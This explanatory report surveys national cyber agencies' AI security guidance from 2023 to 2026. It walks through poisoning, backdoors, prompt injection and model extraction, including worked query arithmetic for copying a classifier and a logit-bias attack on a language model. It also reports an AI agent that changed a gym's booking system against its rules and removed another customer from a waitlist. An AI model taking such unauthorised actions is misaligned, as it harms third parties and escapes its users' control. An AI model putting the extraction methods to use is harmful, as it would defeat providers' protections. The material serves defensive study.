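# National CERT guidance on securing AI systems: what it covers and where it falls short

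## National response teams, their AI guidance and the attacks it addresses

A national CERT (computer emergency response team) is the body a state assigns to coordinate the response to cyber incidents. Since late 2023, these teams and the larger cyber agencies that now house many of them have published a series of documents on protecting artificial intelligence systems from attack. Attackers may tamper with the data a model learns from, copy the model, trick it with crafted inputs or extract private information from it. Nearly all of these documents are guidance, meaning advice with no legal force of its own. They differ considerably in their intended readers and the attacks they cover.

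### What a national CERT is

There is no agreed definition of a national CERT. *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation* (Dominioni and Hinkel, 2025), a brief for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes the usual case as a team that national authorities formally designate as the central point of coordination for incidents. The team manages the response to serious attacks, sends out early warnings and acts as the contact for foreign teams. Many teams go by CSIRT (computer security incident response team) or "national cyber security centre" instead, partly because Carnegie Mellon University holds "CERT" as a registered trademark, but they do much the same work. By the brief's count, 96% of European states have such a team, compared with 59% in Africa and 43% in Oceania.

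The first government response teams covered only government networks. According to *Getting started with a national CSIRT* (2021), a handbook from the Dutch research organisation TNO, governments began to see around 2005 that this was too narrow. The large cyberattacks on Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008 strengthened the case for national coordination.

National response teams have long given advice, and their guidance on AI extends this service to a new kind of system. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, expects national teams to recommend mitigations when they warn of new threats. India's team, CERT-In, handled about 2.9 million incidents in 2025 and issued 1,530 alerts, 390 vulnerability notes and 65 advisories, according to *CERT-In* (2026), from the Indian government's Press Information Bureau.

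National response teams' AI guidance seldom has the word CERT on its cover, because several governments have folded their teams into bigger agencies. CERT-UK became part of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-UK) in 2016. Australia's team is now part of the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC), which belongs to the country's signals intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD). The United States moved US-CERT into the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In New Zealand, the change is visible in which agencies sign the guidance. CISA listed both CERT NZ and the country's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) as partners on an allied guide of January 2024, but the guides of 2026 list only NCSC-NZ. India has kept a separate team under its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology.

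Merging a response team with an intelligence agency probably improves its advice, because the people writing it have closer access to intelligence on real attacks. But the team may also receive fewer reports. Dominioni and Hinkel list integration with the defence sector as a possible cause of distrust between response teams, and a company whose AI system has leaked customer data might also hesitate to call an intelligence agency.

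Here, "national CERT" means any body that holds the national response role or houses the team that does: CISA, NCSC-UK, ASD's ACSC, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, NCSC-NZ, CERT-In, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) and China's CNCERT/CC. The US National Security Agency (NSA) is not one, but it signs many of the same documents and leads some. It was the only American signatory of the March 2026 guide on AI supply chains, according to the partner list in the Canadian Centre's *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations*. This report counts NSA documents that national CERTs have also signed.

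### Advisories, guidelines and directions

An incident advisory is a notice about one event or one threat. On 10 August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and had removed another customer from a waiting list. The assistant was an AI agent, a system in which a model plans steps and uses tools to carry them out with little human intervention. A day later, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a page advising individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks and to have a person review and approve what they do. Such advice is voluntary, and it is useful because it can be published quickly.

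A guideline takes longer to write and stays in use longer. It sets out risks and controls for a whole class of systems and lets readers choose which controls to apply. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, the New Zealand edition of the 2026 supply-chain guide, is not binding and leaves organisations to prioritise measures based on their own risk assessments.

Guidelines can gain force indirectly when regulators or auditors adopt them or contracts include them. In November 2026, India's CERT-In published guidelines for auditing the security of AI systems. Mint's *Centre issues transparency, safety guidelines for AI* describes them as legally binding only for the auditors on CERT-In's approved panel, so they would affect a company that builds AI through its auditor. The guidelines name no legal provision, start date or penalty, according to the Hindustan Times' *Cert-In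 issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework*. The Legal 500's *CERT-In’s AI Security Auditing Guidelines* (2026) advises businesses to distinguish their status from that of CERT-In's directions.

CERT-In's directions are binding. Mondaq's *Strengthening India's Cyber Defence* explains that Section 70B of India's Information Technology Act 2000 empowers CERT-In to call for information and to give directions to service providers, data centres and companies. CERT-In used the power in 2022 to require organisations to report certain incidents within six hours, a rule that the new guidelines extend to AI incidents, according to The Indian Express' *CERT-In sets six-hour reporting deadline for AI security incidents*. The Quint's opinion piece *CERT-In's AI Audit Rules Need Teeth* argues that the only parts of the November document with clear force are the six-hour deadline and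 a duty to keep logs for 180 days, and that this force comes from the 2022 directions.

Elsewhere the power to issue binding orders is narrower. CISA can issue binding directives, but only to federal civilian agencies. In Australia, the power belongs to the secretary of the Department of Home Affairs, not the ACSC. Under the government's Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF), the secretary may issue a direction after considering technical advice, and the head of each government entity must follow it, according to the department's *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF* page. The department's *PSPF Direction Update* (2025) announced that government entities must prevent the use or installation of products from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. In September 2026, Home Affairs also told departments to check their computer systems for weaknesses that AI could exploit, according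 to Playtech's *După incidentul OpenAI, sistemele informatice intră sub lupă*, a Romanian article that relays ABC News. The ACSC's guidance on protecting AI systems that departments themselves run is advisory.

### Securing AI, and defending against attackers who use it

That September order concerns attackers who use AI, which readers often confuse with attacks on AI systems. A criminal who uses a chatbot to write convincing fraudulent emails to a bank's customers is an attacker of this kind. The bank's own AI system is the target if the criminal instead persuades the customer-service assistant on its website to disclose a customer's balance. Advice that would still apply to a bank that ran no AI is usually about attackers who use AI.

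By that test, much of what these teams and agencies published in 2026 is not about securing AI systems. Information Age's *Call to action* reports a June statement in which the Five Eyes cyber agencies (those of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) called for faster patching, fewer exposed systems and tighter access controls, because AI shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. On 26 April, CERT-In had issued an advisory on AI-driven attacks. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), dated 27 May, covers the use of AI as a tool for defenders.

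Some documents cover both attackers who use AI and the security of AI systems. A 38-page blueprint that CERT-In (2026) issued on 25 May deals mostly with the former, but one chapter of about four pages covers the secure adoption of AI systems. Agents that break into other people's systems without being told to are harder to classify. ASD's annual threat report of October 2026, summarised in The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*, treated the "unintended actions of AI agents" as a new threat alongside hackers who use AI. Advisories on such agents belong with guidance on the security of AI systems, since part of the remedy is for operators to limit their own agents.

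### The attacks, in the order in which they strike

With a few more details, the bank's assistant can illustrate every attack. The bank bought a language model from a vendor and trained it further on transcripts of past customer chats. It runs the model on its own servers and has connected it to the account database. A small classifier, trained on earlier fraud cases, screens each incoming message.

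Such a system passes through four stages: data gathering, training, deployment and use. The vendor carried out the first two for the bought model, largely out of the bank's sight. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), the Japan AI Safety Institute's catalogue of eleven attack types, uses a coarser division into a training environment and an operation environment. The four-stage division is more useful for a buyer because it separates the vendor's responsibilities from the bank's.

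In a data poisoning attack, the attacker alters or plants training data so that the model trained on it misbehaves. For example, a fraud ring might open hundreds of chats with a bank's assistant that present a false telephone number as the bank's hotline. If the bank then trains the assistant on the transcripts, the assistant could start giving out that number. *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*, the allied guide that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published in January 2024, notes that incorrect feedback can also manipulate a model that learns from it. If the assistant learns from the ratings customers leave after a chat, the bank would need to guard those too.

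A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Attackers usually plant it during training. For example, an insider at the vendor could train the model to skip the identity check whenever a message contains a certain odd phrase, and the bank's tests would miss this unless a tester happened to type that phrase. Attackers can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, which is why "backdoor" and "data poisoning" often appear together, or by tampering directly with the training program or the finished model. Kiribuchi and colleagues list direct tampering separately as model poisoning.

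Once the bank has installed the model, an attacker can steal its weights, the numbers it learned in training, by breaking into the systems that store them, for example with a stolen administrator password. Kiribuchi and colleagues leave weight theft out of their catalogue, reasoning that ordinary security measures should already be in place. National CERTs are used to dealing with this kind of break-in. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends two defences against model theft: multi-factor authentication that resists phishing, and least privilege, which means giving a user or program only the access its task needs.

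The remaining attacks happen while the system is in use, and several require only the chat window. In model extraction, the attacker uses the model's answers to queries to reconstruct it or make a close copy. A rival could send the assistant a hundred thousand questions and train its own model on the replies. Some guides call this model stealing, a term easily confused with weight theft. A strong server password helps against weight theft and a query limit helps against extraction, but neither helps against the other attack.

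Evasion means changing an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output. For example, if a bank's fraud classifier blocks a scammer's message, the scammer can reword it or swap a few characters until it passes. Unlike poisoning, evasion doesn't change the model.

Privacy inference is learning about training data from a model's outputs, and it comes in several forms:

- Membership inference establishes whether a particular record was in the training data. Had the bank trained only on chats with customers in arrears, a mere "yes" would expose someone's debts.
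- Model inversion reconstructs a typical example of a class. The attacker adjusts an input step by step to raise the classifier's confidence, and ends with a portrait of the messages or customers it treats as fraudulent.
- Extraction of training data recovers actual records. The assistant might repeat an old chat, account number included.

The last of these has happened to a public product. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, researchers reported in November 2023 that ChatGPT released memorised training data at a much higher rate than usual when they told it to repeat one word forever. Some of the data was personal information.

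Prompt injection is text placed in a language model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. A customer could type the instructions, or a fraudster could hide them in white text in a payslip that the assistant reads. Because the assistant can access the account database, the attack may disclose or change account records as well as produce a bad answer.

Documents differ in which attacks they list and how they classify them. CISA's summary of the January 2024 guide lists six threats, including hallucination, in which a model outputs false information, and which can happen without an attacker. Kiribuchi and colleagues include inputs designed to waste computing power and malicious code inside a distributed model. They also note that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists model poisoning under three separate identifiers. To compare two guides,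 a bank has to check which stage and which attack each control addresses, because it will learn little from counting entries.

### The documents, 2023 to 2026

The intended readers of the guidance changed over the three years. The allied agencies wrote first for developers, then for organisations that use or deploy models built elsewhere, and by March 2026 also for buyers. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* notes that the agencies intended the risks in the March guide to inform the questions customers ask vendors. That guide expands a publication that the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) issued in October, and the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) lists seven partner agencies for the revision. Guidance on agents followed in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which NSA (2026) announced on 30 April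 and CISA (2026) on 1 May.

In the table, an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is a structured list of the models, datasets, software and other components in an AI system. Operational technology refers to the computer systems that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines.

| Date | Document | Issuer | Addressee | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | Guidelines for Secure AI System Development | NCSC-UK and CISA, with partners | Developers of AI systems | None |
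| Jan 2024 | Engaging with Artificial Intelligence | Australian Signals Directorate, with agencies from ten other countries | Organisations that use AI | None |
| Apr 2024 | Deploying AI Systems Securely | NSA, with the Five Eyes agencies | Organisations that deploy models built elsewhere | None |
| Oct 2024 | Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing AI Systems | Singapore's CSA | Owners of AI systems | None |
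| May 2025 | AI Data Security | NSA and CISA, with partners | Organisations that train or run AI on their own data | None |
| Jul 2025 | Technical guidelines on bills of materials, version 2, including the AIBOM | CERT-In | Makers and buyers of software | None of its own; an audit item since Nov 2026 |
| Sep 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | CNCERT/CC, with other Chinese bodies | Developers, service providers and users | None of its own |
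| Dec 2025 | Principles for the Secure Integration of AI in Operational Technology | CISA and ASD's ACSC, with partners | Operators of critical infrastructure | None |
| Mar 2026 | AI and machine learning: supply chain risks and mitigations | Australian Signals Directorate, with seven partner agencies | Organisations that develop, deploy or buy AI | None |
| 30 Apr / 1 May 2026 | Careful adoption of agentic AI services | Australian Signals Directorate, with the other Five Eyes agencies and NSA | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | None |
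| 11 Aug 2026 | Notice on the gym-booking agent | Australian Signals Directorate | Individuals, businesses and government | None |
| 15 Oct 2026 | Advisory on AI agents that exceeded their tasks | CERT-In | Indian organisations | None of its own |
| 4 Nov 2026 | AI Security Auditing Guidelines, version 1.0 | CERT-In | Organisations that build, buy or run AI in India or serve Indian users, and their auditors | Binds CERT-In's approved auditors; reporting and log duties rest on the 2022 directions |

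## The allied guides of 2023 and 2024, and model extraction

The three earliest documents in the table all deal with model copying. The arithmetic of this attack is simple, so the attack is a good test of how much the advice helps.

### Guidelines for providers

CISA (2023) announced the first document, which 23 cyber security organisations backed, on 26 November 2023. Besides the Five Eyes agencies, the signatories include bodies from Chile, Nigeria, Israel, Japan and South Korea. Several AI developers, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, contributed to the text.

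NCSC and CISA's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or commissions one, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The bank with the chat assistant is therefore a provider, even though it bought the underlying model. The agencies' main argument is that a company supplying a component should take responsibility for the security of everyone further down the chain, because buyers can rarely see enough of the component to judge its risks. Where the supplier cannot remove a risk, it should tell its customers and advise them on how to use the component securely.

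The document has 17 guidelines in four stages. Most of the text describes an organisation that already does what the agencies recommend ("You document...", "You monitor..."), so readers can compare it with their own organisation.

- Secure design: The provider works out who might attack the system and how, checks that the task needs AI at all, and weighs training a model against buying one. It treats any imported model as untrusted code, because loading a model file can run a program hidden inside it.
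- Secure development: The provider keeps track of its models, data, prompts and logs, documents where they came from, and holds suppliers to its own security standards.
- Secure deployment: The provider controls access to the model and its data, plans for incidents, and tests the system's security before release. The safest setting should be the default or, ideally, the only option.
- Secure operation and maintenance: The provider monitors inputs and outputs, treats major updates as new versions, and shares what it learns from incidents.

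Two passages deal directly with model copying. For the design stage, the agencies advise providers to give users usable outputs without unnecessary detail that could help an attacker. For the deployment stage, they say an attacker can reconstruct a model directly, by acquiring its weights, or indirectly, by querying it. They recommend standard cyber security practice for direct access, and for indirect access, controls on the query interface that detect and prevent attempts to take confidential information. They leave the choice of those controls to the provider.

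### A guide for users

*Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*, from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, is for organisations that use AI, whether they host it themselves or rent it from a vendor. The first of its two parts describes threats under five headings. The second lists twelve questions for the organisation to answer, such as whether it enforces multi-factor authentication and what it will do if something goes wrong.

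The agencies list the threats and the measures separately. The table below pairs each threat with the measures the agencies link to it or, if they link none, with the closest measures in the guide.

| Threat | Mitigation in the guide |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication and least privilege for stores of training data; clean backups; checks on the supply chain of the data |
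| Prompt injection | Logs of inputs, with a watch for frequent, repetitive prompts |
| Adversarial examples (evasion) | None by name; the closest are knowing the system's error rates and logging its outputs |
| Hallucination | Knowing the system's limits; training staff on how far to rely on its outputs; a process for checking them |
| Loss of private data or intellectual property that staff type in | Finding out whether the vendor trains on customers' inputs; private versions of the system; training staff on what they may enter |
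| Model stealing through queries | None by name; the closest is logging inputs |
| Extraction of training data | None by name; the closest is privacy-enhancing technology for systems that handle private data |

The guide's most serious mismatch between a threat and its recommended defenses is in the row on model stealing. The agencies give the example of an insurer whose model gives customers quotes. A competitor requests enough quotes to build a replica and avoids the development costs. The agencies recommend multi-factor authentication and least privilege against "model theft", but these controls only guard against theft of the model's weights. They don't stop the competitor, which can request quotes like any other customer and needs no privileged account.

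### A guide for operators

NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) has a narrower readership. It is for organisations that run externally developed systems on their own premises or in a private cloud, especially where the threat and the value of the system are high. A company that only uses an AI service run by someone else falls outside its scope. In its press release of 15 April, NSA (2024) said the guide was intended for owners of national security systems and companies that supply the US military.

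The first of the guide's three parts covers the environment in which the model will run. Operators should obtain a threat model from the developer, isolate the running model in a hardened container or virtual machine, and encrypt weights, outputs and logs. The second part covers the AI system itself. Operators should inspect a newly acquired model in a separate, secure zone before running it in the company's network. They should keep cryptographic hashes of each release (short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the file) and be able to return quickly to the last good version. The third part covers operation, including access controls, outside audits, penetration tests and monitoring.

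NSA gives model weights a separate heading, which neither earlier guide does. It explains that the weights embody the computing power, data and algorithmic work that went into the model. It advises operators to store them in a protected vault or a separate, highly restricted zone, or to use a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for cryptographic keys. It also advises requiring two people for access, so that one corrupt or careless administrator cannot copy the weights alone, and switching off unneeded hardware communication functions.

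These recommendations are much more specific than those in the earlier guides, although NSA does not grade them by the value of the model, which later proposals for security levels do. A server normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so encrypted storage does little against an intruder who already controls that server. Protection in that case depends on the advice to isolate the running system and monitor the network.

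### How 101 queries copy a model

None of this secure storage matters if an outsider can calculate the weights from the model's answers. Suppose the bank rents out its fraud classifier to smaller lenders. A lender sends 100 numbers that describe a message, known as features, and receives the exact probability that the message is fraudulent. The classifier is a logistic model, one of the simplest and most common kinds. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and converts the sum into a probability:

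p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀ + b))

Here x₁ to x₁₀₀ are the features, w₁ to w₁₀₀ the weights and b the constant. Anyone who knows p can reverse the last step:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀ + b

The attacker chose the features and received p, so the only unknowns are the 100 weights and the constant. Each query gives one linear equation in those 101 unknowns, and 101 independent equations determine the model exactly.

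The easiest way is to start with a query in which every feature is zero. If the service returns 0.2, the constant is ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39. The attacker then sets the first feature to one and leaves the rest at zero. If the service now returns 0.5, the left-hand side is ln(1), which is zero, so the first weight must be 1.39. Another 99 queries of the same kind reveal the other weights.

A limit of 1,000 queries a day would not help the bank, because the attacker needs only about 100. At a tenth of a second per answer, the attack takes about ten seconds.

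This method comes from *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that NCSC and CISA cite when they warn about querying. An API (application programming interface) lets other programs send queries to a model. The researchers trained logistic models on several public data sets and copied each using one more query than the model had features. This took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies gave the same classification as the originals on every input tested. On Amazon's commercial service, the researchers copied a model that recognises handwritten digits with 650 queries in 70 seconds, for seven cents. They attacked only models in their own accounts.

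The number of queries needed to copy a model depends on its number of weights, not on the amount of training data. Copying the bank's classifier would still take 101 queries if the bank had spent years collecting ten million fraud cases to train it. Extraction also makes other attacks easier. A fraudster with a copy of the classifier can test different wordings on it until one passes, without sending the bank any queries to log. Tramèr and colleagues also used a copied face-recognition model to reconstruct the faces of all 40 people in its training data, with about a twentieth of the queries that the same attack would have needed against the original.

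The calculation assumes that the attacker knows the features and sees the probability, but a scammer in the bank's chat window sees only whether a message gets through. Keeping the features secret offers limited protection, because an attacker may be able to work them out. Amazon's service only partly documented how it converted customers' data into features, and the researchers worked out the conversion with extra queries. The largest of those attacks took 1,485 queries and cost 15 cents.

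### What rounding, query limits and monitoring change

If the bank rounds its probabilities to two decimal places, the equations hold only approximately. An answer of 0.50 could stand for anything between 0.495 and 0.505, so the left-hand side of the equation lies between −0.02 and 0.02. An answer of 0.99 is much less informative, because the left-hand side could be anywhere from about 4.2 to 5.3. The attacker therefore chooses inputs that give answers near 0.5, sends more queries than there are unknowns, and finds the weights that best fit all the answers. With rounding, the attacker needs more queries and gets a less exact copy, but can still copy the model.

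The most extreme form of rounding is to return only the label, "fraud" or "not fraud". Even then, an attacker can search for inputs at which the label flips. At those points the probability is one half and the left-hand side is zero, so each one again gives the attacker an equation. Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries on average for this attack, about fifty times as many as with exact probabilities. Training a new model on well-chosen queries instead took 827 on average, and the new model gave the same label as the original on over 99% of inputs.

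Whether a query limit helps depends on how it compares with these numbers. The table applies the bank's limit of 1,000 queries a day to the bank's model and to the averages that Tramèr and colleagues report. The second row assumes that their factor of fifty also holds for the bank's classifier.

| Model | Answer returned | Queries | Time at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, 100 features | Exact probability | 101 | Under a day |
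| Logistic, 100 features | Label only | About 5,050 | 6 days |
| Logistic, several classes | Label only | 26,000 | 26 days |
| Small neural network | Exact probabilities | 5,410 | 6 days |
| Small neural network | Label only | 108,200 | 109 days |

A limit can therefore delay an attacker by months when combined with sparse answers, but on its own it does not delay the copying of a small model. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that copying a neural network from labels alone would cost an attacker less than paying for the service. But limits usually apply to an account, so an attacker with ten accounts divides every figure in the last column by ten.

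Monitoring may miss the attack or detect it too late. Queries with 99 zeros would stand out in a log, but the attacker can use any 101 records that are independent of one another, including records of real messages. The Australian Signals Directorate and NSA both tell organisations to look out for frequent or repetitive inputs, yet a hundred or so varied records sent over an afternoon are neither frequent nor repetitive. NSA's advice to watch for attempts to "aggregate inference responses" fits this attack better, but an alert after the 101st answer comes too late to keep the model secret. Logs may still help the bank identify the culprit and enforce its contract.

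None of the three guides mentions a query limit by name. Their most useful advice for the bank is to return less information. NCSC and CISA recommend this as a general design principle. NSA recommends returning only the minimum the task requires, but it gives model inversion as the reason and doesn't mention extraction.

### One layer of a language model

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) described the first extraction of some of the weights of a commercial large language model, a month before NSA published its guide.

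The attack also relies on linear algebra. To choose the next token (a word or part of a word), a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. It calculates these tens of thousands of scores by multiplying a much shorter list of internal numbers by a matrix, the model's last layer. If the short list has 1,024 entries, the long lists of scores can vary in only 1,024 independent ways. An attacker who collects more than 1,024 long lists and counts how many are independent learns the length of the short list, which is the model's "width". The attacker can also recover the matrix from the same data, except for a linear transformation that remains unknown.

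Commercial services did not return all the scores. OpenAI's returned only the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens, but it let users raise the scores of tokens they chose, a setting called logit bias. The researchers raised the scores of four tokens at a time and compared them with a fifth, which let them work out all the scores. They recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12, and confirmed widths of 1,024 and 2,048. For one version of GPT-3.5, they found the width for about $200 and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost about $2,000. OpenAI had agreed to the experiment and confirmed the results.

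OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues also assessed possible defences. Adding enough noise to the scores would prevent the attack but could make the model less useful. To limit queries per prompt, the provider would have to store every user's queries and pool them across accounts, because one attacker can pose as many users. The pooled records would themselves be a privacy risk. Attackers can often evade the existing tools for detecting malicious queries. The simplest measure is to stop customers from using logit bias and log probabilities in the same query, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive.

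The November 2023 guidance, to which OpenAI and Google both contributed, included advice to leave unnecessary detail out of answers. That advice covers this attack well. But developers used logit bias for legitimate purposes, such as keeping a model's output to a fixed format, and providers could not tell from the advice whether such uses made the setting necessary.

The 2024 result is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers saw no obvious way to extract more than the last layer, and no immediate practical harm from extracting it. They left open whether such attacks were any worse than distillation, which was already possible using the services' ordinary answers.

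### Distillation on an industrial scale

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another, without recovering the original's weights. Researchers distinguish between a copy that behaves identically on every input, which the 101 queries produce, and one that performs about as well on the tasks the copier cares about. Distillation aims for the second. Companies also routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model against its terms of service.

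In February 2026, three leading US developers disclosed large extraction campaigns against their models, according to Just Security. OpenAI wrote to a US House committee on 12 February, saying that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that, according to OpenAI, Chinese companies had moved over the previous year from collecting models' written reasoning to multi-stage processes that also generate and clean data.

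The most detailed figures are in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026. The company claimed that three Chinese laboratories had held more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

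A limit per account is a poor defence against this copying. On these figures, the average account made fewer than 700 exchanges over a campaign that lasted weeks or months, so it would never have reached the bank's limit of 1,000 a day. According to Anthropic, banning accounts doesn't achieve much either, because the resellers who provide the access replace each banned account. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests.

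By September, Anthropic's numbers had grown. It now named seven laboratories and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single operation by Alibaba, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which summarizes a report in The Hacker News. On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), which names six companies and dates the activity back to at least late 2024. It describes copiers who switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one, and who test the answers they receive for signs of countermeasures.

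The counts of accounts and exchanges are the companies' own claims. Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies, but its February post contains no data an outsider could check. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since the same post argues for export controls on chips. China has rejected the accusations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Computer Weekly points out that the companies making the accusations are also widely accused of training on other people's work without permission.

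The size of the copiers' gains is even less certain. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, called them "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but the company could not quantify them precisely. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure distillation's role in China's AI industry as a whole. Large-scale copying seems likely, since several developers and three agencies describe similar methods, but there is much less support for the claim that it explains the quality of Chinese models.

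Anthropic's response goes well beyond the guides of 2023 and 2024. It has built classifiers that look for coordinated activity across many accounts, tightened identity checks on the types of account that copiers abuse most, and begun sharing technical indicators with other laboratories and cloud providers. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful as training data. Even so, Klein saw no "silver bullet". According to Tom's Hardware, copiers also buy logs of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts. The developer cannot detect this by monitoring queries, because the copier sends none.

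### Which guide protects against which attack

An attacker who steals a model's weights gets an exact copy at once, and the evidence is in server and login records. An attacker who extracts a model through queries may access the server only as a customer, so the evidence is in the query logs. Both end up with the same thing if the model is as small as the bank's classifier, but with a large language model, only the attacker who steals the weights gets the original.

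| Guide | Weight theft | Extraction through queries |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines for Secure AI System Development | Partly: access controls and standard security practice | Partly: controls on the query interface and less detailed outputs, with no method specified |
| Engaging with Artificial Intelligence | Yes, in outline: multi-factor authentication, least privilege, monitoring of attempts to copy system data | Describes the threat, but offers only general logging |
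| Deploying AI Systems Securely | Yes, in detail: isolated storage, encryption, access by two people | Partly: minimal outputs and monitoring of queries |

NCSC, CISA and NSA recommend hashes and digital signatures for model files. These show whether someone has altered a file, but they don't prevent or detect theft, because copying a file doesn't change its hash.

Together, the guides protect far better against theft of a model's weights than against extraction through queries. That is understandable, since response teams have decades of experience with break-ins. An organisation can also keep outsiders off its servers without losing customers, but it has to let customers query the model because it sells the answers.

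### The charge of vagueness

Critics found the advice too general from the start. The day after the first document appeared, SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023) called it a "curious collection of common sense suggestions" that repeated long-held security principles. The complaint is fair on model extraction, because none of the three guides specifies how many queries a provider should allow or how many decimal places it should return.

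The agencies give reasons for this. NCSC says it based its *Machine learning principles*, to which the November 2023 document refers readers for more detail, on a generic machine-learning workflow so that the principles would apply to any type of data, algorithm or deployment environment. NCSC and CISA add that attackers differ in skill and method, so each organisation should weigh the advice against its own uses and threats. NSA makes the same point and warns that good practice will change as research advances.

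The query counts partly support keeping the advice general. A limit of 1,000 queries a day would not protect a classifier with 100 features, but it would have stretched the attack on OpenAI's ada, which took up to 20 million queries, to as long as 55 years for a single account. No single limit would suit both models. General advice also lasts longer. The sentence about unnecessary detail still applied when researchers discovered the attack through logit bias, a setting that a fixed list of forbidden settings written in 2023 might well have omitted.

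But general advice can still include a method. The agencies could tell providers to count the weights in their model, estimate how many answers one attacker could collect in a month across several accounts, and reduce the detail of the answers if the number of answers is close to the number of weights. This method would work for any type of data and any deployment environment, and an auditor could check whether the provider had followed it. It would have little effect on distillation, where the copier wants the answers themselves, so providers of large models would also need the kind of monitoring across accounts that Anthropic describes.

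## The 2025 guide to AI data security, and data poisoning

In May 2025, six agencies followed these broad guides with one solely about the data used to train and operate AI systems. NSA's AI Security Center wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with CISA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Canada is the only Five Eyes country not represented. The guide is intended for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including US defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

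The agencies reason that a model learns its decision logic from data, so an attacker who can change the data can change the decisions. Much of their advice is about keeping data unchanged. That advice works well against someone who tampers with a finished dataset, but hardly at all against someone who gets bad data into the dataset before it is finished.

### Six stages, ten practices and three risks

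The agencies assign data-security tasks to each of the six stages of an AI system's life in NIST's risk management framework. They also mark which of three risks apply at each stage: the data supply chain (data from third parties), maliciously modified data, and data drift (input data that gradually stops resembling the training data).

| Stage | Main tasks for data security | Risks |
|---|---|---|
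| Plan and design | Threat modelling, privacy by design | Supply chain |
| Collect and process data | Integrity checks, encryption, access controls, anonymisation | Supply chain, malicious modification |
| Build and use the model | Protection from tampering, a secure training environment | Supply chain, malicious modification |
| Verify and validate | Security tests, adversarial tests, checks on data integrity | Supply chain, malicious modification |
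| Deploy and use | Strict access controls, secure interfaces, monitoring for odd behaviour | All three |
| Operate and monitor | Risk assessments, incident plans, audits, secure deletion | All three |

The agencies want organisations to repeat the fourth stage's verification whenever new data or user feedback enters the model, and to protect that data as carefully as the original training data. The bank with the chat assistant would therefore have to treat each new batch of customer transcripts as training data from the day it collects them.

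Most of the ten general practices would suit any database. Organisations should classify their data by sensitivity, encrypt it in storage and in transit, keep it on certified devices, erase old drives properly and reassess the risks regularly. They should process it on trusted infrastructure, including secure enclaves, which are isolated from the rest of the computer. The agencies also recommend protecting privacy by techniques such as masking personal details or adding measured amounts of noise, but warn that these can require a lot of computing power.

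Encryption and access controls keep outsiders from reading or altering the bank's transcripts. They don't help if a fraud ring has already planted a false hotline number by chatting with the assistant, because the bank will protect the ring's chats along with everyone else's. The three practices that deal most directly with poisoning are hashes, digital signatures and provenance tracking (a verifiable record of where data came from and how it changed).

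### How a hash and a signature protect a dataset

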